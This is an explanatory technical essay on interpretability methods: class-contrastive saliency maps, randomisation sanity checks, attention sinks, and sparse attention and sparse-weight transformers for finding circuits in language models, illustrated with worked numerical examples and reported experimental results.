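A map of one class's logit leaves out the pixels' scores for other classes. Consider a linear model with three pixels, whose scores are 3, 2 and −1 for class A and 4, 0 and −2 for class B. Each class's logit is the sum of its scores, so A has 4, B has 2, and the model predicts A.

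| Pixel | Score for A | Score for B | Contribution to A's lead | Probability of A without the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |

Pixel 1 has the highest score in A's map, and removing it lowers A's logit from 4 to 1. But it lowers B's logit even more, so the probability of A rises from 0.88 to 0.95. A's map is therefore accurate for A's logit but misleading as an explanation of why the model chose A over B.

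### How a class wins a pixel

Gupta and Arora's method, Competitive Gradient-times-Input, computes a gradient-times-input map for every class. The chosen class wins a pixel in either of two cases:

- its score is positive and higher than every other class's score
- its score is negative and lower than every other class's score

The final map shows the chosen class's own score for each pixel it wins and zero for the rest. The method needs no training, but it needs a gradient for every class, or a thousand per image on ImageNet.

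Comparing scores across classes makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Gupta and Arora rely on a property called completeness, which requires the scores in a map to add up to the class's logit. Gradient-times-input has this property exactly in ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by λ multiplies each logit by λ, and differentiating f(λx) = λf(x) at λ = 1 gives

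Σ_i x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

For a network with bias terms, they found that the sum of the scores still rose roughly in proportion to the logit.

Completeness lets them treat each score as a pixel's vote for a class. They reason that a pixel that votes more strongly for a losing class may be irrelevant to the winning class. This reasoning doesn't extend to class activation maps, which combine the feature maps of a late layer into a heatmap. Chowdhury (2024) points out in *CAPE* that these maps show only which regions matter more within one map and can't be compared meaningfully across classes.

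In the three-pixel example, A wins only pixel 2. It loses pixel 1 because B's score is higher, and it loses pixel 3 because its score of −1 is not as low as B's −2. The competitive map for A is therefore (0, 2, 0), whereas the contributions to A's lead are (−1, 2, 1).

Competition has corrected the most serious error in the original map, because pixel 2, whose removal would leave the two classes tied, now ranks first. But the competitive map gives pixels 1 and 3 zeros, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Pixel 1 favours B, and removing it raises the probability of A by 7 points. Pixel 3 favours A because it lowers B's logit by more than A's, and removing it lowers the probability of A by 15 points. The map's total of 2 equals A's lead only because these two missing contributions cancel.

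The size of a surviving score can also mislead. Suppose class A gives two pixels scores of 5 and 0.5, and class B gives them 4.9 and 0. A wins both pixels, so its competitive map is (5, 0.5). But the pixels contribute 0.1 and 0.5 to A's lead over B, so the second matters five times as much as the first to that lead. Because the winning class keeps its full score however small the margin, a pixel that scores highly for nearly every class can still dominate the map.

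An unlikely class can remove pixels too. Suppose the three-pixel model has a third class, C, with scores of 0, 3 and −20. Its logit is −17, so its probability is practically zero and the prediction doesn't change. But C scores higher than A on pixel 2, which leaves A with a blank map even though the model predicts A with 88 per cent confidence.

### Why a scrambled network gives a nearly blank map

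Gupta and Arora designed competition to pass the randomisation check. Gradient-times-input has trouble with this check because multiplying an image by almost any gradient produces something that resembles the image. With random weights, every class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score. Gupta and Arora calculate that the chosen class then keeps about one pixel in k, where k is the number of classes, so its map goes nearly blank.

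Their own rule keeps about twice that many, because a class can also win with the lowest score. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chosen class has the highest score with probability 1/k and the lowest with probability 1/k. Subtracting the rare cases in which all the scores have the same sign and the class wins nothing gives

share of pixels kept = (2/k) × (1 − 2^(−k))

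The share of values that survives is 75 per cent for two classes, 20 per cent for ten and 0.2 per cent for a thousand. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, of which about 300 would survive with a thousand classes. The scrambled map is therefore almost blank when there are many classes, but most of it would remain if there were only two.

The 2019 experiments agree with the calculation for many classes. Gupta and Arora randomised one layer at a time in VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers. Gradient-times-input still showed the outline of a bird whichever layer they chose, while the competitive map was almost blank each time, including when they randomised only the last layer. They also applied the competition to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a logit back through the network, and much of the bird disappeared from those maps too. In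 the second version of the check, they trained a digit classifier on shuffled labels to more than 98 per cent accuracy. The outline of a 3 remained in the ordinary map but disappeared from the competitive one.

It is less clear why a trained network's map survives the same treatment. Gupta and Arora observe that the predicted class usually has a logit two to four times as high as the others. By completeness, the scores for that class must have a larger sum, so it should win more pixels. They simulated two classes that share half of their important pixels and found that a substantial part of the score remained in both the shared and the unshared half.

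Gupta and Arora add that if each class puts most of its score on 20 per cent of the pixels, two classes should compete on only 4 per cent. That estimate doesn't extend to many classes. With nine rival classes whose pixels are independent of each other, the chance that none of them scores highly on a given pixel is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, and with 999 rivals it is effectively zero. The predicted class would then have to win almost all of its pixels in direct competition. The pictures suggest that it wins enough of them to show the object, but Gupta and Arora judged the maps by eye and did not run an erasure test.

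### What passing the randomisation check is worth

A method can easily pass the check by blanking its map when the weights are scrambled. Suppose an edge detector, which failed the 2018 check, returns its picture only when the network gives some class a probability above 0.5, and a blank image otherwise. A network with a thousand classes and random weights rarely gives any class a probability that high, so scrambling the weights would usually blank the picture, and the edge detector would pass. For the trained network, it would still show only edges.

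Competitive maps are better than this because the trained gradients determine which pixels survive. But the blank map is largely due to the number of classes, and would appear even if the trained network's surviving pixels were the wrong ones. A stricter comparison would keep the same number of pixels from both networks, for example the top 5 per cent by winning margin, and look for the bird again.

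The check can also fail a method that works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace this to the images that testers use. If a picture contains only a digit, the map for a trained network should highlight that digit, but a random network may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, since the choice of task influences both what the network learns and which images the tester uses.

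To separate the two influences, they built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should respond to different parts of the image. In one task, they placed photographs from two groups of classes side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs until it reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, then both highlighted only the espresso. With a random network, or one without the fine-tuning, the two methods highlighted both photographs.

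Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad. Their evidence is mostly example maps, and Shah and colleagues found in the same year that gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the irrelevant half of similar paired images, so guided backpropagation may still be unreliable. The experiment does show that the result of the check depends on the task. Images with a known relevant half would also be a more demanding test of class competition than a scrambled network, because a blank map would fail it.

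### Subtracting the other classes

Competition for pixels is all-or-nothing, while subtraction preserves how far each class is ahead. The simplest version subtracts one class's map from another's, which gives (−1, 2, 1) in the three-pixel example. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, 2021) uses such differences as counterfactual maps to show what separates one class from another.

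A network with many classes needs a rule for weighing the rivals. One answer is contrastive relevance propagation, a 2018 extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe and modify. The original method works backwards:

1. Start with the logit of the chosen class as the relevance of its output neuron, and give every other output neuron zero.
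2. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed.
3. Repeat for every layer until the relevance reaches the pixels.

For layers whose inputs are never negative, the rule in step 2 is

R_n = Σ_m R_m × a_n w⁺_nm / Σ_k a_k w⁺_km

Here a_n is the output of neuron n, R_m is the relevance of neuron m in the layer above, and w⁺ is the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative. A neuron that contributes equally to two classes can get the most relevance, although it doesn't help to distinguish them.

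The contrastive version changes only step 1. It gives the chosen class its logit z and each of the other N − 1 classes −z/(N − 1). Iwana and colleagues object to the equal penalties. In a small network they construct, two rival classes cancel the relevance of the neuron that supports the chosen class, so the method credits the wrong input. They also found that the method worked less well for classes that closely resemble many others, such as the water ouzel among ImageNet's roughly 60 kinds of bird.

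Their own method weighs the rivals by probability. It starts from the gradient of the chosen class's probability p_t with respect to each logit:

chosen class: p_t (1 − p_t)

every other class: −p_t p_n

Suppose the chosen class has a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.70, and its two rivals have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05.

| Method | Chosen class | Likely rival | Unlikely rival |
|---|---|---|---|
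| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Softmax-gradient relevance propagation | 0.21 | −0.175 | −0.035 |

The likely rival now gets five times the penalty of the unlikely one. A class such as C, whose probability is almost zero, no longer affects the map.

Iwana and colleagues (2019) report that this method outperformed the other relevance-propagation methods on 50,000 ImageNet images, both at locating the right object and in a test that masked the most relevant patch. The maps separated objects well, and the one for a picture labelled "spider web" left out the spider almost entirely. The method did poorly when the object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it, because the competing classes overwhelmed the chosen one.

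These maps still don't divide the chosen class's lead among the pixels. In both contrastive methods, the starting values add up to zero and the propagation rule preserves the total, so the pixel scores also add up to zero until the last step, which removes the negative ones. A reader therefore can't see which pixels counted against the prediction, as happened with pixel 1 in the competitive map. More recent methods do show these pixels. BiCAM, by Su and Luo (2026), keeps negative values in class activation maps for vision transformers. In a picture with an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" marks the elephant as support and the zebra as evidence against, and its map for "zebra" reverses the two.

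### Explaining the probability directly

The same weights arise without any special propagation rule if the map explains the probability instead of the logit. By the chain rule, the gradient-times-input map of a probability is

map of p_t = p_t × (map of z_t − Σ_n p_n × map of z_n)

where the sum runs over all classes, including the chosen one. For two classes this is p_A(1 − p_A) times the difference between their maps. In the three-pixel example the factor is 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.105, and the map is (−0.105, 0.21, 0.105). It has the same signs and proportions as the contributions to A's lead, including the two that competition hides.

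Methods that mask parts of the image and record the output can use probabilities just as easily. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes a picture of a dog and a cat in which the cat's region gets a low score for "dog". When the cat is visible, the probability of "cat" rises and the probability of "dog" falls, because the probabilities add up to one.

Researchers mostly explain logits, even though explaining softmax outputs works well on paper. Gupta and Arora tried gradients of the softmax outputs and mention in a footnote that they did not lead to good methods. Walter and colleagues blame the flatness of the softmax function. The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999, so the map of a confident prediction almost vanishes and may suffer from rounding errors.

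The log-odds, ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)), avoid this problem. They equal z_t − ln Σ exp(z_n), where the sum is over the other classes. Their gradient gives the chosen class a weight of 1 and each other class a weight of −p_n/(1 − p_t). In the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the weights are 1, −0.83 and −0.17, in the same proportions as before but without the vanishing factor. For two classes, the log-odds are the chosen class's logit minus the other's, so their map is exactly (−1, 2, 1).

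If gradients misrepresent how a deep network responds to the removal of a pixel, a weighted difference of those gradients can misrepresent it too. Subtraction removes what the classes share, but it also makes errors in the individual maps more prominent, because the remaining differences are smaller than the original scores.

### A softmax over classes at every pixel

Walter and colleagues take a middle course between winning and subtracting. The first version of their paper, which Walter and colleagues released in March 2025 under the title *Now you see me!*, calls the procedure VAR and gives it three steps:

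1. Compute a map H_c for every class c in a chosen set K.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax across the classes, M_c = exp(H_c/t) / Σ_k exp(H_k/t), with a temperature t of 0.1.
3. Multiply H_c by M_c, and set the result to zero unless M_c exceeds 1/|K| by at least 0.01, where |K| is the number of classes in the set.

Several classes can keep the same pixel. If a pixel's scores for four classes are 1, 0.95, 0 and 0, the softmax turns the first two into 0.62 and 0.38. Both values exceed 0.26, so both classes keep the pixel, while under Gupta and Arora's rule only the first would. Walter and colleagues consider this an advantage because related classes often depend on the same features, and subtraction would remove them.

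The softmax depends on absolute differences between scores, so the scale of the maps matters. With two classes, a pixel is kept only if its scores differ by more than about 0.004. If each of 50,000 pixels carries a tiny share of the logit, hardly any would pass without rescaling the maps first. The project page for *Now you see me!* lowers the threshold from 0.01 to 0.005, which halves the required difference.

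Which rivals to include matters even more. Walter and colleagues suggest a set that the user picks in advance, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and the least probable. In the three-pixel example with the extra class C, the last option compares A with C instead of B:

| Map for class A | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | 2 | −1 |
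| Competitive, against B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| VAR, against B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| VAR, against C | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution to A's lead over B | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Replacing B with C removes pixel 2, the strongest reason for the prediction, from the map and restores pixel 1, which counts against it. Neither VAR map is a mistake, since "why A and not B?" and "why A and not C?" have different answers, but a reader has to know which class A was compared with. *DiffCAM* (Li, 2025) makes the reference explicit by explaining how each case differs from a group of examples that the user selects. *CASE* (2025) relies instead on the competition between the network's own logits.

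Pixel 3 shows another weakness of VAR. Its softmax value depends on the difference between the classes' scores, which favours A, so VAR keeps the pixel. But the map displays A's own score, which is negative, so it marks the pixel as evidence against A.

The 2025 version tested localisation on 2 × 2 grids of ImageNet photographs. Region attribution is the share of a class's positive scores that falls in the quadrant showing that class, so an evenly spread map would score 0.25. Walter and colleagues also ran an insertion test on blurred photographs, where higher scores are better. The table gives results before and after VAR for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM is a class activation map that weights feature maps by their average gradient, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by guided backpropagation.

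| Method | Region attribution, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Region attribution, transformer | Insertion, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
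| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

On ResNet-50, region attribution rose by 0.24 on average, but insertion scores rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. On the transformer, region attribution rose for all five methods while insertion scores fell for three and stayed the same for two. The contrast was largest on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, where region attribution with Guided Grad-CAM rose from 0.95 to 0.97 while the score on a version of the insertion test that counts correct predictions fell from 0.81 to 0.53.

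The grid test also gave VAR an advantage. Walter and colleagues set K to the four classes in each grid, so VAR used information about which objects were present that the methods it improved on did not have. On ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, region attribution for ResNet-50 rose by only 0.04 on average.

They attribute the weak insertion results to the features VAR selects. On a coffee mug it highlights the handle, which distinguishes a mug from a beer glass, while a map scores well on an insertion test by restoring the whole mug. This is plausible, since a feature can distinguish two classes without being enough to identify either. If this explanation is right, removing the highlighted pixels should have a strong and specific effect, and three examples in the paper suggest that it can. In one, a network classified a picture as a zebra with certainty. Erasing the pixels that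 guided backpropagation marked for "bison" reduced the probability of "zebra" to zero, so the bison map must have covered the zebra too. With VAR, erasing the bison pixels left "zebra" at 0.97, and erasing the zebra pixels reduced it to 0.01.

Three selected pictures are too few to draw a conclusion from, and VAR's bison map may simply have contained fewer pixels. A deletion test over many images, erasing the same number of pixels for each method, would show whether the pattern is general. The test should also track the difference between two classes' logits, because the map is meant to explain that difference.

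VAR made all five methods more sensitive to randomised weights, and guided backpropagation and gradient-times-input improved most. Walter and colleagues treat these results with caution, citing a 2023 critique which found that randomising a network tends to preserve the scale of its activations, and they compare each method only with its own VAR version. Comparing classes removes image structure that all the maps share, which is an improvement on guided backpropagation, whose maps nearly copy the image. However, VAR also applies a threshold, so some of the change may come from pixels that the threshold blanks out.

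The version of *Hidden in Plain Sight* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tests 18 attribution methods and 7 network designs, up from 5 methods and 6 designs in the first version, from 2025. Its summary reports gains of up to a factor of two. In the first version, region attribution for guided backpropagation on ResNet-50 rose by a factor of 2.5, so the newer figure must rest on different results or a different measure, and the 2025 figures shouldn't be used in place of the final ones. The abstract, last revised in February 2026, names the grid test and the randomisation check but no insertion or deletion test. The grid test and randomisation check support the claim that class competition focuses the map. It remains unclear whether the focused map identifies the pixels behind the decision. The only broad evidence from the first version, the insertion scores, showed little improvement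 on one network and a decline on others.

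## Sparse attention between tokens in language models

Comparing classes helps when a network chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model poses a different problem because a word influences the output through many steps. The model splits text into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. At every token, each head computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, and the layer adds the resulting weighted sums to the token's hidden state.

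A link is a connection through which one token draws on another in one head of one layer. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 299,520 possible links in a text of 64 tokens. Softmax makes the links from one token compete only within one head of one layer, because only those weights have to add up to one. A model can therefore have concentrated weights in every head and still draw on most of the text.

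### Explanations as paths

Each layer works on hidden states that earlier layers have already mixed, so an explanation has to follow attention links across layers. If token 2 attends to token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 attends to token 2 in the second, information from token 1 can reach token 3 even though neither layer links them directly.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, count such paths by multiplying matrices:

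paths = (A_L + I) · … · (A_2 + I) · (A_1 + I)

The entry of A_l for tokens i and j is 1 if token i draws on token j in layer l, and 0 otherwise. The identity matrix I accounts for the hidden state that every token carries over from the previous layer. If an entry of the product is zero, no path connects the two tokens.

The number of paths through a model grows quickly with depth. If every token draws on itself and two others in each of 12 layers, 531,441 (3¹²) paths lead to the last token. The explanation of a model can therefore be very long even if each layer has few links.

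### Why heads put weight on the first token

Softmax weights have to add up to one even when no token is useful to the head. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call this token an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. By that standard, 77 to 99 per cent of the heads in four open models had one. The share was still 70 to 91 per cent on random tokens, so the sink has little to do with the first token's meaning.

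The weight on the first token adds little to the head's output. A head sums value vectors, which it computes from the hidden states, and Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. They also trained small models in which every head had an extra position, with a learned key that attracts weight and a value vector of zeros. The sink moved there in 73 per cent of heads and disappeared from the first token, with almost no change in the loss. When they gave the extra position a large fixed value vector instead, most of the sinks there disappeared and the first token became a sink again. Heads therefore seem to need a position where they can put weight without affecting the sum.

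Attention sinks can badly distort measures of how concentrated attention is. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and each of 100 other tokens 0.002. The Gini index of the weights is 0.79. But if the first token's value vector is zero and the other value vectors are equally long, the head is averaging the other 100 tokens, and the Gini index of the contributions is 0.01.

The sink still has an indirect effect. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes it as an implicit gate:

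head output ≈ (1 − sink weight) × (weighted average of the other tokens)

In the example, the sink reduces the head's output to a fifth of the plain average. A high weight on the first token therefore means the head is mostly switched off. It isn't evidence that the first word mattered, and deleting that word would probably move the sink to the next one.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that in a task that requires a response only at a trigger position, a softmax model with low loss must have a strong sink at all non-trigger positions. In experiments, models with one layer and one head put nearly all their weight on the first token, as predicted. With ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, models solved the task about as well without a sink.

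Sparsemax and entmax have the same problem, because their weights also add up to one. When no token is relevant to a sparsemax head, the head can still give the first token a weight of exactly 1, which looks like a perfectly concentrated explanation.

### Attention without a fixed total

One remedy is sigmoid attention, which stops links from competing by computing each weight from that link's score alone, as 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so the weights need not add up to one. When Gu and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models with about 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2 to 0.4 per cent. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to add up to one during training raised the share to 30.2 per cent, which suggests that the fixed total causes the sinks. At a billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the share from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, but the loss rose slightly, from 3.07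 to 3.10.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and added a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The head can then shut itself off without a sink. They compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any one token:

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token, % | Perplexity |
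|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| Separate for every number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the value vectors before they are summed | 0.221 | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

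The last row fits the explanation especially well. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and the sink stays almost as strong as before. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can close and depends on the current token.

These changes make the weights easier to interpret, but anyone interpreting a gated model has to look at the gate too. When the gate has one value per head, it reduces a head's output to about a sixth on average, so a head with sharply focused weights may contribute almost nothing. The length of the value vectors also still matters.

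Removing the sink doesn't concentrate the remaining weights either. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a related design, which adds a learned constant e^b to the softmax denominator:

new weight = softmax weight × g, where g = Σ exp(score) / (Σ exp(score) + e^b)

All the weights in a head shrink by the same factor, so their ranking and proportions stay the same. For example, if g is 0.5, weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18 become about 0.23, 0.18 and 0.09.

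Most of this research aims to improve models rather than explanations. Qiu and colleagues found that the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark at 128,000 tokens, versus 31.7 without gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence for gating extends only to that length and to models with 15 billion parameters.

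### Penalising every link

SPARTAN, a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move, takes a more direct approach and penalises every link. Lei and colleagues argue that ordinary attention is a poor guide to which objects affect each other, because a model can use any object whose weight isn't zero while giving higher weights to objects it doesn't need. No cutoff on the weights can reliably separate the two groups. SPARTAN therefore gives each link a gate that is either open or closed, and its training penalises the number of paths through open gates.

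Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, revised in 2026, adapted the method to language models that have already been through their main training. The gate on each link is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors that determine the attention score and σ is the sigmoid function. The head then computes

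output for token i = Σ_j A_ij × (softmax weight)_ij × v_j

where A_ij is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, and v_j is the value vector. The open links' weights needn't add up to one, and a head can close all its gates, so it no longer needs a sink. In the sparse GPT-2, weight on the token that marks the start of the text dropped sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer on.

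Adding up the gates' probabilities gives the expected number of links. Three gates with scores of 2, 0 and −4 have probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.02, or 1.4 expected links. Training minimises

expected number of links + λ × (prediction loss − target loss)

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the loss is above the target, λ rises and training concentrates on restoring the predictions. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and training closes more links. Links in all heads and layers now compete, because each has to improve the predictions enough to justify its cost.

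The penalty counts links, whereas SPARTAN's counts paths. It penalizes two links in the same layer as much as two links in a chain, although the chain also creates an indirect path from its first token to its last. Training therefore does not directly favor short paths.

| Model | Parameters | Length of training texts, tokens | Original loss | Target loss | Links left, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
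| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. The targets are slightly above the original losses and correspond to a rise in perplexity of about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo. The sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. Training on a single GPU took one week for GPT-2 and two for OLMo. A preliminary test used a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. About 0.4 per cent of the links stayed active, and accuracy on two retrieval tasks changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

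An attention function whose weights must add up to a fixed total could not reach the sparsity that Draye and colleagues report for GPT-2, because it leaves every token with at least one link in every head. In a text of 64 tokens, that is at least 64 of a head's 2,080 possible links, or 3 per cent, about fourteen times the share they report.

OLMo-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 0.44 per cent of its possible links in a text of 512 tokens is still nearly 600,000 links. Nobody could read them all, so explaining a particular behaviour still requires picking out the links that matter for it.

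A closed gate also doesn't remove all of a token's influence. The token adds nothing to the sum, but the softmax in the formula above still includes its score, so it can change the weights of open links. Suppose a GPT-2 head has one open link with a score of 5 and 63 closed links with scores of −5. GPT-2 divides the scores by 8 before applying softmax, which gives the open link a weight of 0.05. If the closed links' scores fall to −10, the open link's weight rises to 0.09, although no gate has changed.

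### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, such as heads and links, that reproduces one of its behaviours. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, describe as replacing a component's activations with reference values and measuring the change in the output. One task uses the prompt "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", which the model should complete with a number above 63. The procedure works as follows:

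1. Run the model on the prompt and on a corrupted version, here with the year 1301.
2. Replace one head's or link's activations with those from the corrupted run, and record how much the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones falls.
3. Rank all the heads or links by this effect.
4. Keep the top k and freeze the rest at zero or at their average activation.
5. Find the smallest k that preserves at least 90 per cent of the preference.

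Step 4 is the test of faithfulness. It resembles the sufficiency test for words, except that it removes parts of the model instead of parts of the text. On the main tasks, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many links as the sparse models. On a separate prompt that requires GPT-2 to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61.

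The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer active links than the original, and the sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer, but their circuits are at most 97 times smaller. The original models' circuits had therefore already left out most links, and part of the reduction in circuit size comes from having fewer links to choose from.

The ranking may also make the original circuits look larger than necessary. Like leave-one-out, it gives low scores to heads that can substitute for each other, so the search adds many other heads before it reaches one that the model needs. A sparse model probably has fewer substitutes, so the same simple search works better on it.

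Keeping 90 per cent of a preference doesn't guarantee a complete explanation either. Suppose three heads add 5, −2 and 1 to the preference, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the first head gives 5, which is above the 90 per cent threshold, but it leaves out the −2, the strongest evidence against the answer.

Sparse attention also made it easier to trace individual steps. Draye and colleagues used a replacement model that represents GPT-2's non-attention layers as internal units, many of which respond to recognisable concepts. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 per cent of the influence that units for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than forty heads in the original model. All five carried information directly from the word "large" to the last token. Across ten such analyses, the sparse model needed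 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the influence between units.

All these circuits describe the retrained model, so they can't explain the original model's decisions. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2, only 40 to 50 per cent were the same. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they aim to reorganise the computation.

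The low overlap also weakens Barez and colleagues' suggestion that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, since a model can work without them. The original model may have used many of those links, and training may have found a different way to do the same work.

Draye and colleagues themselves warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

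### Making the weights sparse instead

Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information but leaves the calculations within each token dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the network's learned weights sparse instead. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

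They trained the models on Python code and looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One circuit for that task has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 connections. At the same prediction loss on the training data, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. This figure can't be compared directly with those of Draye and colleagues, because a connection here is a single weight rather than a link between tokens.

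Gao and colleagues found that the model still performed the task when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average activation, but did much worse when they removed only the circuit. They also used one circuit to predict new errors, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later attention head compares the result with an attention sink. If the average is too low, the attention weight goes to the sink and the model predicts a single bracket. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did so in both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

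The cost is much higher than for sparse attention:

| | Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A trained model | Training from scratch |
| Nonzero share | 0.22 to 0.44% of links | About 0.1% of weights in the sparsest models |
| Main cost | Loss higher by 0.02 to 0.04 | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than a dense model of similar ability |
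| Largest scale | 7 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters |

For a model of fixed size, sparser weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think their models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability and that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Size depends on what counts as a part, how much of the behaviour the circuit must preserve, and what replaces the removed parts. A small circuit can also contain nodes that nobody understands. They therefore spent about a day examining each of three circuits by hand, and found that some nodes also responded to patterns unrelated to the task.

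To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. They describe these results as preliminary.

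## Accuracy and stability when few features carry the prediction

Draye and colleagues removed more than 99 per cent of a language model's attention links with little loss of accuracy, but other kinds of competition have lowered accuracy by several points. The loss depends partly on how information is distributed across the features. Many features may each carry a little of it, several may carry the same information, or some may be informative only in combination. This distribution also affects whether retraining a model produces the same explanation.

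### Many weak signals

Suppose 25 yes-or-no columns each match the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that follows one column is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five columns is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

A faithful map of the 25-column vote gives every column equal weight. That vote is right 85 per cent of the time, so limiting the model to five columns loses almost half of its advantage over guessing. Better training can't recover this loss, because each discarded column holds information that the others lack.

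The limit reduces accuracy much less if the features differ in accuracy. If one of the 25 columns is right 90 per cent of the time, the best weighted vote of all 25 is right only 93 per cent of the time.

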